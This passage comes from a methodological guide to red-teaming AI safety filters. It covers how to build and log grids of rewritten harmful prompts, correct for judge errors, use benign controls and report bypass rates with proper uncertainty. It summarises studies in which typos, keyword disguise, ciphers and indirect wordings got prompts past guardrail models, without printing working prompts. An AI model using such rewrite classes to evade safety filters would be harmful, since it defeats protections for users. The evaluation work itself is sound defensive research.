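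Excluded prompts may also come mostly from a few relations, so a low overall share of exclusions can hide a relation that loses many of its cells. Yang and colleagues label an answer "disputed" if the reviewers can't reach a stable decision. They leave disputed answers out of the rates but keep them in the published data. Of the 465 disputed answers, 365 came from two of the 21 methods, both involving encoded text.

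A complete exclusion rule includes the questions for the raters, the number of votes needed, and how to handle empty output or a refusal from the rewriting model. It should also set a minimum share of valid prompts, such as 80%, below which the tester repairs the relation or reports it separately. The tester does not change the rule after the filter has run, and keeps the excluded cells in the published grid.

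### When the raters are wrong

Even careful raters make mistakes. Their true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of harmful items that they correctly call harmful. Their false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless items that they wrongly call harmful. If the true rate is the share of items that really are harmful, the raters correctly flag TPR × true rate and wrongly flag FPR × (1 − true rate). Adding the two gives

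observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this equation to judges that decide whether an attack produced a harmful answer. In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but its verdicts give success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The error rates below follow from those figures.

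| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Observed rate | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Judging errors can also create a difference between two relations in the same grid. For example, raters may miss harm in a language they read poorly and overestimate it in a dramatic fictional framing. Using the same raters for every relation doesn't make the comparison fair if they find some relations harder to judge.

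If the tester knows the error rates, solving the equation for the true rate corrects the result:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model judges and estimating the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of items whose true labels are known. In the example, the correction gives 50% for both systems: (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for system B.

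The correction works only if it uses each system's own error rates. Suppose the tester pools the two calibration sets and uses the averages, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. The corrected rates are then 38% and 62%, and the false difference grows from 14 points to 23.

The denominator, TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's J. The smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates to correct both models' results gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model.

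Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the things being compared, but warns that a similar J doesn't prove that pooling is safe. In the example above, J is 0.60 for both systems, yet pooling still makes the comparison worse. Comparing the TPR and FPR separately is better. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance for each system and each attack method, which in a filter grid means for each relation.

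Accepting harmless prompts distorts a filter's measured bypass rate more than rejecting harmful ones. In the earlier example of 200 rewrites, 160 are harmful and the filter passes 20 of those, a bypass rate of 12.5%. If the raters have a TPR of 90% and never accept a harmless prompt, they will typically keep 144 harmful prompts, including 18 that the filter passed. The rate is still 12.5%, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same proportion. If the raters also accept a quarter of the 40 harmless prompts, they add ten prompts, about nine of which the filter passed. The measured rate rises to 27 in 154, or 17.5%.

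Wrongly accepting harmless prompts therefore tends to do more damage than wrongly rejecting harmful ones. This is a reason to use strict raters, but only if they wrongly reject harmful prompts equally often whether the filter passed or blocked them. Prompts that people struggle to recognise as harmful may also be hard for the filter to recognise. Strict raters would then remove too many of the harmful prompts the filter missed, making the filter look better than it is.

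### Benign controls

Benign controls can reveal a filter that achieves a low bypass rate by blocking anything that looks unusual. The invented results below show the share of prompts that each of two filters blocks.

| | Filter P | Filter Q |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, original wording | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, rewritten | 94% | 97% |
| Harmless, original wording | 3% | 3% |
| Harmless, rewritten | 5% | 70% |

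Filter Q has the lower bypass rate, 3% compared with 6%. But it also blocks most of the rewritten harmless prompts, which suggests that it reacts more to how a prompt is written than to the request itself. People who mix languages or make many spelling mistakes would find it almost unusable. Testing harmless prompts only in their original wording would miss this problem, since both filters block 3% of those.

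The best controls are harmless prompts that the tester writes to match each harmful base prompt in topic, length and sentence structure, so that the two differ only in whether the request breaks the policy. If the harmful prompt asks for instructions for [X], its control might ask for instructions for a permitted activity in the same field. Raters should check the rewritten controls too, since a bad translation could make one harmful.

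As a control, Zhou and colleagues also tested the language models on 250 prompts from XSTest, a public set of safe prompts that contain sensitive-looking words. They counted the prompts that a model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one rewritten form. The share was 6% for both GPT models, 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3. These shares are similar to the shares of harmful requests whose responses became unsafe after rewriting, so the rewrites seem to have made the models less predictable on both safe and harmful prompts.

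However, the XSTest prompts didn't match the harmful ones in topic, and Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of rates too closely. Some of the difference between models may come from which sensitive words each one reacts to. C-SafeQA has no harmless set, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't measure how often models refuse normal requests.

Matched controls can also help measure the raters' errors. If the tester mixes rewritten controls with the rewritten harmful prompts, the share of controls that the raters call harmful estimates their false positive rate for each relation. This estimate will probably be too low, because a prompt that was harmless from the start is easier to recognise as harmless than one that lost its harm through a small change. The tester can make the estimate more realistic by adding some rewrites from which an expert has removed the forbidden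 action or target.

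## Running and publishing the whole grid

By this stage the tester has a frozen list of base prompts, a fixed list of relations and a file of follow-up prompts that reviewers have checked. Running the filter is mostly mechanical, but results can still go missing. A script may crash halfway, a filter may return something unreadable, or the tester may decide afterwards that one relation was a bad idea. Readers who see only a final percentage can't tell that any of this happened. To keep results from going missing unnoticed, the tester can list every cell before the run and account for each one afterwards.

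### The procedure

```
BEFORE THE RUN
  for each base prompt p:
      add p to the list of base runs
      for each relation r:
          add cell (p, r) to the cell list, with an identifier
  record the filter version, threshold, settings and repeats,
      and the rules for combining repeats and handling errors
  publish a hash of the lists, prompts, records and a random value

THE RUN
  for each base run and each cell:
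      send the prompt to the filter
      log the date and the raw output

AFTER THE RUN
  give each cell the first state that applies:
      harm lost   reviewers rejected the follow-up prompt before the run
      not run     the filter never received the prompt
      error       the filter returned no usable decision
      slipped     the filter passed the prompt
      blocked     the filter flagged the prompt
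  stop unless the five counts add up to the planned total
  compute every published rate from the log
```

The states are checked in order, so each cell gets exactly one state. If a cell's prompt is no longer harmful, the cell is excluded from the rate, but the prompt still goes through the filter and the log records the filter's decision, so that readers can see how much the exclusion changed the rate. Benign controls need a separate list of states, because the filter is correct to pass them.

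With 200 base prompts and ten relations, the planned total is 2,000 cells. Suppose the log contains 1,640 blocked cells, 210 slips, 120 cells with lost harm and 18 errors. These add up to 1,988, so the program stops until the tester has found the other 12. If the filter never received them, they count as "not run".

### What the list and the settings prevent

The cell list makes it hard to drop results quietly. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that papers sometimes report a result on a benchmark after testing only part of it, without mentioning this or explaining how they chose the part. The audit gives full credit only for a stated number of items, because readers can't check a phrase like "the test set". A published list of 2,000 identifiers allows a stricter check, since a reader can look for each one.

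The recorded settings help readers interpret differences between results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, gives the example of the language model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on an exam-style benchmark with one testing program and 48.8 with another. The format keeps both scores with their identifiers, programs and settings, and links each to a file of per-question results. For hosted systems, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks for the access date, the version identifier and a description of the other safety components, as far as the tester can observe them. The date matters most if a developer updates a filter without changing its name.

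The tester must also set the rule for errors before the run. In Young's test of ten open filters, two sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict. When a verdict is missing in a live system, the surrounding software may stop the prompt or let it through. The tester should therefore record such a cell as an error and state what the live system would do. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of outputs that could be converted into a label, which would reveal a filter that often gives no clear answer.

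None of these records can show that the prompts were a fair choice. They show only what happened to the cells on the list.

### What a hash can prove

If the tester publishes a file's hash before the run and the file itself afterwards, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the published one.

A plain hash protects the contents less well than it seems to. If a developer suspects that the list comes from a public set of prompts, it can hash likely versions until one matches. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the standard solution, a commitment scheme:

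com = Commit(m; ρ)

Here m is the file, ρ is a random value and com is the published code. The scheme must be hiding, which means that com reveals nothing about m. It must also be binding, which means that nobody can feasibly find a second file that fits the same com. In practice, the tester can add a long random value to the file before hashing it and reveal that value along with the file.

The date of publication matters as much as the code. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts in one file and recorded the file's hash in git, a system that stores successive versions of files. The paper argues that the history would show any tampering. But someone who controls the only copy of a git history can rewrite it, so this works only if outsiders hold a copy.

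*LuthorSQL* (2026), which tests a model that writes database queries, discloses the same weakness. The researchers hashed their plans but kept them in a private repository and relied on their own records to show the timing. They did not store the plan for one run until they stored its results. They intend to use an external registry in future. A filter tester can use one from the start, or send the hash to the filter's developer and to an outside group on the same day.

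As with preregistration, even a reliable date doesn't rule out an earlier trial. A tester could privately run 30 relations, choose the ten that produced the most slips, publish a hash of those ten and run them again, and every check in the procedure would still pass. A tester could also publish hashes of several lists and later reveal only the most convenient one, so a registry entry should state the tester's name and the number of lists registered.

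Committing to a grid before the next version of the filter exists gives better protection. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tested this approach on 20 language models with two tasks known to have no real effect. Settings that produced a false finding on one model failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for one task and 32 of 44 for the other. A researcher would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model. Successive versions of one filter are probably more alike than models from different companies, so relations chosen because one version failed them could produce failures in the next version more often than those settings repeated their false findings.

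Another option is to let someone else run the test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam in which developers submit their models before seeing the secret tasks, and one group runs everything and then releases the material. Developers couldn't tune a filter to the tasks, and a critic couldn't try the tasks on it beforehand.

### A table with every cell

The invented results below cover five base prompts and four relations. Each margin shows the number of slips divided by the number of valid cells with a decision.

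| Base prompt | Original | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | blocked | blocked | blocked | slipped | blocked | 1 of 4 |
| P2 | blocked | blocked | harm lost | blocked | blocked | 0 of 3 |
| P3 | slipped | slipped | slipped | slipped | error | 3 of 3 |
| P4 | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked | not run | 0 of 3 |
| P5 | blocked | blocked | blocked | slipped | blocked | 1 of 4 |
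| Slips | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 17 |

The bottom-right figure covers only the follow-up cells. Of the 20 planned, 12 were blocked, five slipped, one lost its harm, one had an error and one was not run. The slipped cells are P1-R3, P3-R1, P3-R2, P3-R3 and P5-R3. P3 also slipped in its original wording.

The right-hand column shows that P3 accounts for three of the five slips. The bottom row shows that three different prompts slipped under R3. An overall rate would hide both patterns, which need different fixes. The filter seems not to recognise P3 as harmful at all, whereas P1 and P5 slip only under R3.

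A table with 2,000 cells is too large for a printed page, but the tester can print the row and column summaries and publish the full table as a file. The file should include even the results that the tester would rather not discuss. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) has a comparable list of predictions and marks each one as held or refuted, apparently including some that no section of the paper discusses.

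### Bounds for missing decisions

Errors and cells that were not run leave the true rate uncertain. Let V be the number of valid cells, S the number of slips, and M the number of valid cells without a decision. The lowest possible rate assumes that the filter would have blocked all the missing cells, and the highest assumes that they would all have slipped:

S / V ≤ bypass rate ≤ (S + M) / V

In the table, V is 19, S is 5 and M is 2, so the bypass rate lies between 26% and 37%. Leaving out the two missing cells gives 29%, but this assumes that they would have had the same bypass rate as the others. That is often unlikely. For instance, a filter may time out on the longest prompts, which come mostly from the relation that adds harmless text.

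Missing cells affect the other rates differently. The violation rate is between 2 in 15 and 3 in 15, or 13% and 20%. The union rate is between 60% and 80%, because P4's missing cell could be its first slip. The error on P3 doesn't affect the union rate, since P3 has already slipped. In the larger example, with 1,880 valid cells, 210 slips and 30 cells without a decision, the bypass rate is between 11.2% and 12.8%. These bounds account only for the missing decisions, not for the uncertainty from sampling prompts.

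Even a precise percentage can exclude many of the cases tested. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, language models had to choose the day with fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The researchers reran invalid answers once, excluded those that were still invalid, and discarded a model if over half its answers were invalid. With one configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the second day in 62.90% of valid answers. The results table doesn't give the denominator, but 39/62 is the only fraction with a denominator from 50 to 100 that rounds to this figure. Apparently 38 answers were missing, so the share for all 100 pairs could be anywhere from 39% to 77%.

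Dropping unclear verdicts can also make a dataset look complete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* page describes tests of six language models with 113 attack programs and 50 prompts, or 33,900 combinations. The dataset excludes unclear and empty verdicts, and the display shows 48 items as "100% observed". That label can describe only the combinations that remain. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 50 prompts, fails on 25 and gets unclear verdicts on the other 15. Without the unclear verdicts, its success rate is 29%, but the rate across all 50 prompts could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

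Sometimes a whole relation is missing from the results. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran twelve kinds of attack on language models but excluded one from the results because of a problem with the automated evaluator. Because they disclose this, readers can estimate its possible effect. The average rate of unsafe answers for the other eleven was 18.65%. If all twelve attacks had equal weight, the full average would lie between 17.1% and 25.4%.

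### When the full product is too large

A tester who can't run every cell can draw a random sample or use a covering array, a smaller set of tests designed to include certain combinations of values. A pairwise covering array includes every pair of values at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four parameters, two with three values each and two with two. The parameters have 36 combinations before any restrictions, and nine tests cover all the permitted pairs.

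This doesn't help with a plain grid of base prompts and relations, because the grid has only two factors and covering every pair of values means running every cell. Wan and Wang (2026) point this out in *M3-Test* for tests that combine a changed image with a changed question.

An array saves work if the grid has more factors. Suppose each base prompt goes through ten relations in five languages at three strengths, which makes 150 versions. Pairing every relation with every language takes at least 50 of them, and 50 are enough if the tester rotates the strengths so that each also appears with every relation and every language. However, the tester would miss a slip that occurs only with one combination of relation, language and strength, unless that combination is among the 50.

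Wan and Wang compared the two methods on a grid they had run in full. They gave four models questions about images and combined five kinds of image damage with five kinds of text change, each at four strengths, for 400 combinations per question. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly under each change alone but got wrong under at least one combination. With 25 tests per question, random sampling found 40% to 46% of these questions, depending on the model, and pairwise arrays found 51% to 57% on average. Testing the strongest changes first found 61% to 68%.

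Arrays were better than random sampling at finding failures, but results varied between arrays. For one model, the worst of 64 arrays found 41% of the affected questions and the best found 61%. A tester who generated several arrays and chose one after seeing the results could noticeably change the outcome, so the tester has to fix the array and its random seed in advance. For two of the models, 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations still failed elsewhere in the grid.

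Random sampling is usually better for estimating a rate. If every cell has the same chance of selection, the sample's bypass rate is an unbiased estimate of the full grid's rate. A covering array doesn't guarantee this, because the tester chooses the cells for coverage and some values may appear more often than others.

A random sample of cells doesn't work for the union rate, however. If a prompt would slip under h of n relations and the tester tries B of them at random, the probability of finding at least one slip is

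1 − C(n − h, B) / C(n, B)

where C(n, B) is the number of ways to choose B items from n. With 20 relations, two of which would get the prompt past the filter, a random five find a slip only 45% of the time. The measured union rate would be much too low.

It is often better to draw whole base prompts and run every relation on each. Running 20 relations on each of 50 prompts takes 1,000 runs, the same as running five on each of 200 prompts. It gives fair estimates of both the bypass rate and the union rate, but the sample contains fewer different requests. With either method, the planned total is the number of cells drawn, and the tester also reports the size of the full grid and the seed.

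### Fifteen models and 200 prompts

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, ran a grid close to the one described here. They tested 13 open filters and the general-purpose model Mistral, which they prompted in two ways to act as a filter. They used 100 clearly unsafe prompts from a public set and 100 safe prompts as controls. Their rewrites included five kinds of typo, six ways of disguising keywords, three ciphers and a set of indirect wordings. They wrote the indirect wordings by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

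These 15 rewrites of 100 unsafe prompts make 22,500 follow-up cells across the 15 models. The table below shows the typo results for four models.

| Model | Unsafe originals missed | Missed with one kind of typo | Missed with at least one of five kinds | Safe originals blocked | Safe prompts with typos blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 6–13% | 20% | 0% | 0–2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 34–43% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
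| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 0–1% | 2% | 1% | 7–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 40–62% |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the 20% is what an attacker could achieve by choosing the most evasive typo for each prompt. It is a union rate except that it leaves out the original wording. The five kinds of typo produced 11, 6, 13, 9 and 8 slips, or 47 in 500 cells, a bypass rate of 9.4%. Those 47 slips came from only 20 prompts, which got through with an average of more than two kinds of typo each. From the same cells, a report could truthfully give 9.4%, 13% (the rate for the kind of typo with the most slips) or 20%.

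The four Granite Guardian models missed almost none of the unsafe prompts with typos, but they also blocked between 7% and 62% of the safe ones, depending on the model and the kind of typo. The other 11 models never blocked more than 3%. With one method of disguising keywords, the Granite Guardian models blocked at least 92 of the 100 safe prompts. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that these models had learned to flag disguised keywords whether or not the request was harmful. If the test had used only unsafe prompts, Granite Guardian would have looked clearly better than the other models.

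The choice of relations again strongly affects the average. Over all 15 rewrites, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 378 of 1,500 prompts, or 25.2%. Without the three ciphers, it missed 133 of 1,200, or 11.1%. A ciphered request is dangerous only if the protected model can decode it. Bassani and Sanchez note that most language models understand the kinds of rewriting they used, but they don't count the rewrites that lost their harm, so their grid has no equivalent of the "harm lost" state.

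The published percentages are also not enough to calculate every rate. ShieldGemma 9B missed 28 of the 100 originals and 197 of the 500 prompts with typos. If it missed all five typo versions of those 28 originals, they account for 140 misses. The other 72 originals account for the remaining 57 misses in 360 cells, a violation rate of 16%. If it caught every typo version of the 28, all 197 misses came from the other 72, and the violation rate was 55%. The table is consistent with both. A list of cell identifiers and states would let readers calculate the exact rate without revealing any harmful text.

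The paper also contains a small discrepancy of the kind that automatic calculation prevents. The text reports that Llama Guard 3 8B missed 30% of prompts under the best keyword disguise, but the results table gives 32%. The 30% is the figure for the model in the next column.

The results describe open filters from early 2025 or earlier, with at most about nine billion parameters, and cover only English. Bassani and Sanchez also warn that their 100 unsafe prompts are so blatant that a good result may not carry over to subtler ones. Failures are easier to interpret, because a filter that misses a blatant request containing a typo has a definite weakness.

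### Publishing outcomes and withholding prompts

Bassani and Sanchez decided not to share their research materials until the weaknesses had largely been fixed. This keeps the successful rewrites from people who might misuse them, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the results.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should normally publish the result for each test item, including its content and the model's response. Every test already produces this information, but researchers usually discard it after calculating an average. For a safety filter, however, publishing a prompt that slipped through gives readers a working way past the filter.

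Most of the statistical value is in the outcomes, so the tester can publish every cell's identifier, policy category, relation class and state while restricting access to the prompt texts. Even this can reveal too much if an identifier points to a numbered prompt in a public set and the relation comes with an exact recipe, because anyone can then reconstruct the slipped prompt. In that case, the tester should publish only the class of the relation and restrict either the recipe or the key that links identifiers to prompts.

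Other researchers already divide their material in this way. Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts, templates and code, but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) separates a public set of sanitised material from a restricted archive, and offers reviewers a cryptographic commitment to the archive. An auditor can then confirm that the archive hasn't changed since the researchers committed to it. The commitment doesn't show that the archive was complete, but the auditor can check this by comparing the archive with the published list of cells.

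Restricted material must be in good order to be useful. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the code for 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% ran without modification and only 6% included ethical considerations. Some exposed harmful content without any warning. Before publication, someone outside the team should therefore try to reproduce the rates from the public log, and an authorised reviewer should rerun a few restricted cells.

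The developer of the filter should hear about the slips before the public does. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends contacting affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. It also recommends releasing working examples where appropriate, because attackers will find time to recreate a method but defenders often can't. That argument is stronger for an open filter, which many organisations may be running without the developer's knowledge, than for a single commercial filter, whose developer can receive the examples privately.

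*ADVERSA* (2026) withheld the prompts that had broken through the safeguards of three companies' models but did not notify the companies, on the grounds that the general methods were already well known. This reasoning doesn't transfer well to a filter grid, because the developer may know that paraphrases cause trouble in general without knowing which of 2,000 cells failed.

Early notice also gives the developer a chance to influence the report. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that academic papers can selectively report successful attacks, while developers can favour successful defences. The tester should therefore set the publication date when sending the notice and leave the recorded states unchanged. If the developer repairs the filter before publication, the tester can report a second run with its own version number. That run should also include fresh prompts, because the developer may have trained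 on the disclosed ones.

### Comparison with Kaur's reporting template

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes a template for tests that find no harmful output from an AI model. The tester fills in its 22 fields once for each model and category of harm. The fields include the procedure, the exact numbers of trials and harmful outcomes, the number of answers per prompt and a minimum detectable effect chosen in advance. Many of the others concern statistical power and confidence intervals.

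The most useful field for a filter test is the unit of a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that failed but not the share of answers. A filter log is ambiguous in the same way when a cell fails in one of five runs, unless the tester records all five decisions.

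Exact counts seem to be rare. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result for a yes-or-no measure of harm that included both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials.

But the template has no field for planned trials left out of the count. A tester who planned 2,000 cells and dropped 300 could complete every field correctly with a sample size of 1,700. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, fills part of this gap. Testers following it report whether they used the full test set and, if not, how many items it contained and how they chose the subset. They also report whether they registered the pass threshold in advance.

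In the template, Kaur asks for a positive control, which the cell log lacks. This is a system known to have the fault, on which the tester measures how often the procedure finds it. For a filter, the tester could run the grid on a deliberately weakened version. If the grid finds few slips there, finding few in the real filter is poor evidence that the filter is robust. Kaur also asks how often the procedure finds harm in an acceptable system, because a test that fails good and bad systems equally often can't tell them apart.

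A filter report can combine the two approaches by adding a line to the template that gives the planned total and the counts of all five states, and links to the public log. For the larger example, that line would read "2,000 planned, 1,640 blocked, 210 slipped, 120 harm lost, 18 errors, 12 not run".

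## Calculating the rates and their uncertainty

A tester with a complete log can calculate the rates with a few divisions. It is harder to estimate how much the rates would change with different base prompts drawn from the same categories, because the cells in a grid aren't independent. The following invented example is small enough to check by hand.

### An invented grid of 50 prompts and six relations

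A tester applies six relations to each of 50 base prompts and tests one filter on the results, which gives 300 follow-up cells. All 300 are valid and have a decision. Relations R1 to R6 have 3, 5, 4, 12, 6 and 6 slips, 36 in total, spread unevenly over the base prompts.

| Base prompts | Original wording | Slipped follow-ups for each | Slipped follow-ups in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | slipped | 4 | 16 |
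| 4 | blocked | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | blocked | 1 | 12 |
| 30 | blocked | 0 | 0 |

These counts are enough to calculate all five rates.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base slip rate | 4 / 50 | 8% |
| Bypass rate | 36 / 300 | 12% |
| Violation rate | (36 − 16) / (300 − 24) = 20 / 276 | 7.2% |
| Worst single relation (R4) | 12 / 50 | 24% |
| Union rate | (4 + 4 + 12) / 50 = 20 / 50 | 40% |

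The violation rate leaves out the four prompts that slipped in their original wording, along with their 24 follow-up cells and 16 slips.

A developer who reported only R1 could truthfully give a bypass rate of 3 in 50, or 6%. A developer who kept only the 30 prompts that never slipped past the filter could report 0 slips in 180 cells. A critic could keep only the four prompts that slipped past it unchanged and report 16 in 24, or 67%. No margin of error can correct such figures, because the formulas are valid only if the tester chose the prompts and relations without looking at the results.

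Suppose that reviewers had found 30 of the 300 follow-up prompts harmless before the run, and that the filter passed ten of those. The tester subtracts the ten from the numerator and all 30 from the denominator, so the bypass rate is 26 in 270, or 9.6%. The rest of the example uses the original grid, with 300 valid cells.

### Why 300 cells are not 300 independent tests

*New Report* (2026), an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The same distinction applies to the 12% bypass rate. If a filter always makes the same decision on the same input, its bypass rate on these 300 cells is 12%, with no margin of error. But a buyer usually cares about other requests of the same kind, and 12% is only an estimate of the rate for those.

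The usual margin of error for a percentage assumes independent trials. It starts from the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another. For a rate p and n independent trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 300) ≈ 0.037

This gives 12% ± 3.7 percentage points, but the margin is too small because the six follow-ups of a base prompt all make the same request, and a filter that misses the request in one form is more likely to miss it in another.

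The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. In a filter grid, a cluster is one base prompt with its follow-ups. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines ρ as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, the results for one prompt's follow-ups are no more alike than those of any other cells, and if ρ is 1, they are always the same.

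For yes-or-no results, the tester can calculate ρ by counting pairs. Six follow-ups form 15 pairs, so the 50 prompts have 750 pairs between them. Each of the four prompts with four slips has six pairs in which both cells slipped, and each of the four prompts with two slips has one. That makes 28 pairs in 750, or 3.7%. If the cells were independent, both would slip in only 0.12², or 1.4%, of pairs. Dividing the excess by the variance of a single cell gives

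ρ = (0.0373 − 0.0144) / (0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 0.22

The design effect translates this correlation into a loss of precision. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines it as the variance of the clustered sample divided by the variance of a simple random sample with the same number of observations. With m cells per prompt, it is approximately

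1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 5 × 0.22 = 2.1

The standard error grows by a factor of √2.1, or about 1.45, so the margin of error increases from 3.7 to about 5.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the bypass rate is therefore about 6.6% to 17.4%, compared with 8.3% to 15.7% if the cells were treated as independent. The 300 cells estimate the rate about as precisely as 143 independent ones would.

The tester can check this without calculating ρ by using each prompt's share of slips, which is 67% for four prompts, 33% for four, 17% for twelve and 0% for thirty. These 50 shares have a standard deviation of 0.194, and 1.96 × 0.194 / √50 is again 5.4 points.

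Nearly all the clustering in this grid comes from the four prompts that slipped past the filter unchanged. Among the other 46, two slips on the same prompt are barely more common than expected by chance, and the violation rate is 7.2% ± 3.1 points with or without the correction for clustering. The tester therefore has to calculate a separate design effect for each rate.

Corrections of this size are common in real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on public benchmarks. One of these, MGSM, has 2,500 items made from 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, a structure much like a metamorphic grid. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, which has many questions about each reading passage, the ratio was just over 3.

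Because of clustering, adding base prompts usually improves precision more than adding relations. If the bypass rate and ρ stayed the same, 100 base prompts with three relations each would give a margin of about 4.4 points from the same 300 cells. With 50 prompts, the margin would never fall below about 4.2 points, however many similar relations the tester added. Three relations cover fewer kinds of rewriting than six, though, so a tester who cares most about the union rate may still prefer 50 prompts with six relations each.

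These intervals don't account for uncertainty from the choice of relations. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same point about language-model tests in general. Differences caused by the choice of prompt wording, judge or temperature don't shrink as the number of items grows, so a larger test can have a narrow interval around a figure that another reasonable setup would not reproduce. With 5,000 base prompts, the invented grid would have a margin of about half a point, but the result would still apply only to R1 to R6.

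### Resampling whole prompts

Testers can use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of quantities that simple formulas don't cover, such as the gap between the union rate and the rate for the worst single relation. It draws new samples from the existing one and recalculates the quantity each time. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average but accepts it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators.

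In a filter test, the program should draw base prompts, not cells. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of language models' defences against social engineering, did this with 20 families of related scenarios, keeping all the variants of each family it drew. The procedure works as follows on the invented grid.

1. Draw 50 prompt identifiers at random with replacement, so that some prompts appear more than once and others not at all.
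2. For each prompt drawn, include its original decision and all six follow-up decisions.
3. Calculate every rate from this new grid.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the results for each rate, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the interval.

The interval for the bypass rate is then about 7% to just under 18%. It extends slightly further above 12% than below because a few prompts account for many of the slips, which the symmetrical ± 5.4 can't reflect. The interval for the union rate is 26% to 54%, which is wide because each prompt contributes only one result, however many relations the tester runs.

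Resampling the 300 cells individually would break up the groups and give roughly the same ± 3.7 points as the formula for independent trials. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

If invalid cells leave prompts with different numbers of valid cells, step 3 should divide all the slips in the resampled grid by all its valid cells. Averaging the prompts' own shares would give a prompt with two valid cells as much weight as one with six. A resample can also leave a conditional rate with no eligible cases, for example if the filter blocked only one prompt in a small category and the resample leaves that prompt out. *Beyond Detection* omits such resamples, and if the real grid has no eligible cases, it reports the rate as undefined instead of zero.

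The bootstrap is less reliable with few prompts and rare slips. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items, each with 84 answers, to check an effect on harmful answers. The standard test gave a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) of 0.025. One version of the bootstrap gave 0.18, although the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples. Some resamples contained almost no harmful answers, which made the estimated standard errors unstable. The researchers relied on the 0.025, but a reader could reasonably conclude that 20 items were too few to show whether the effect was real.

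Two filters that run on the same grid should share the same draws. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares versions of a language model in this way, keeping each prompt's responses from all the models together. The gain comes from the models finding the same prompts hard. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between A and B as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

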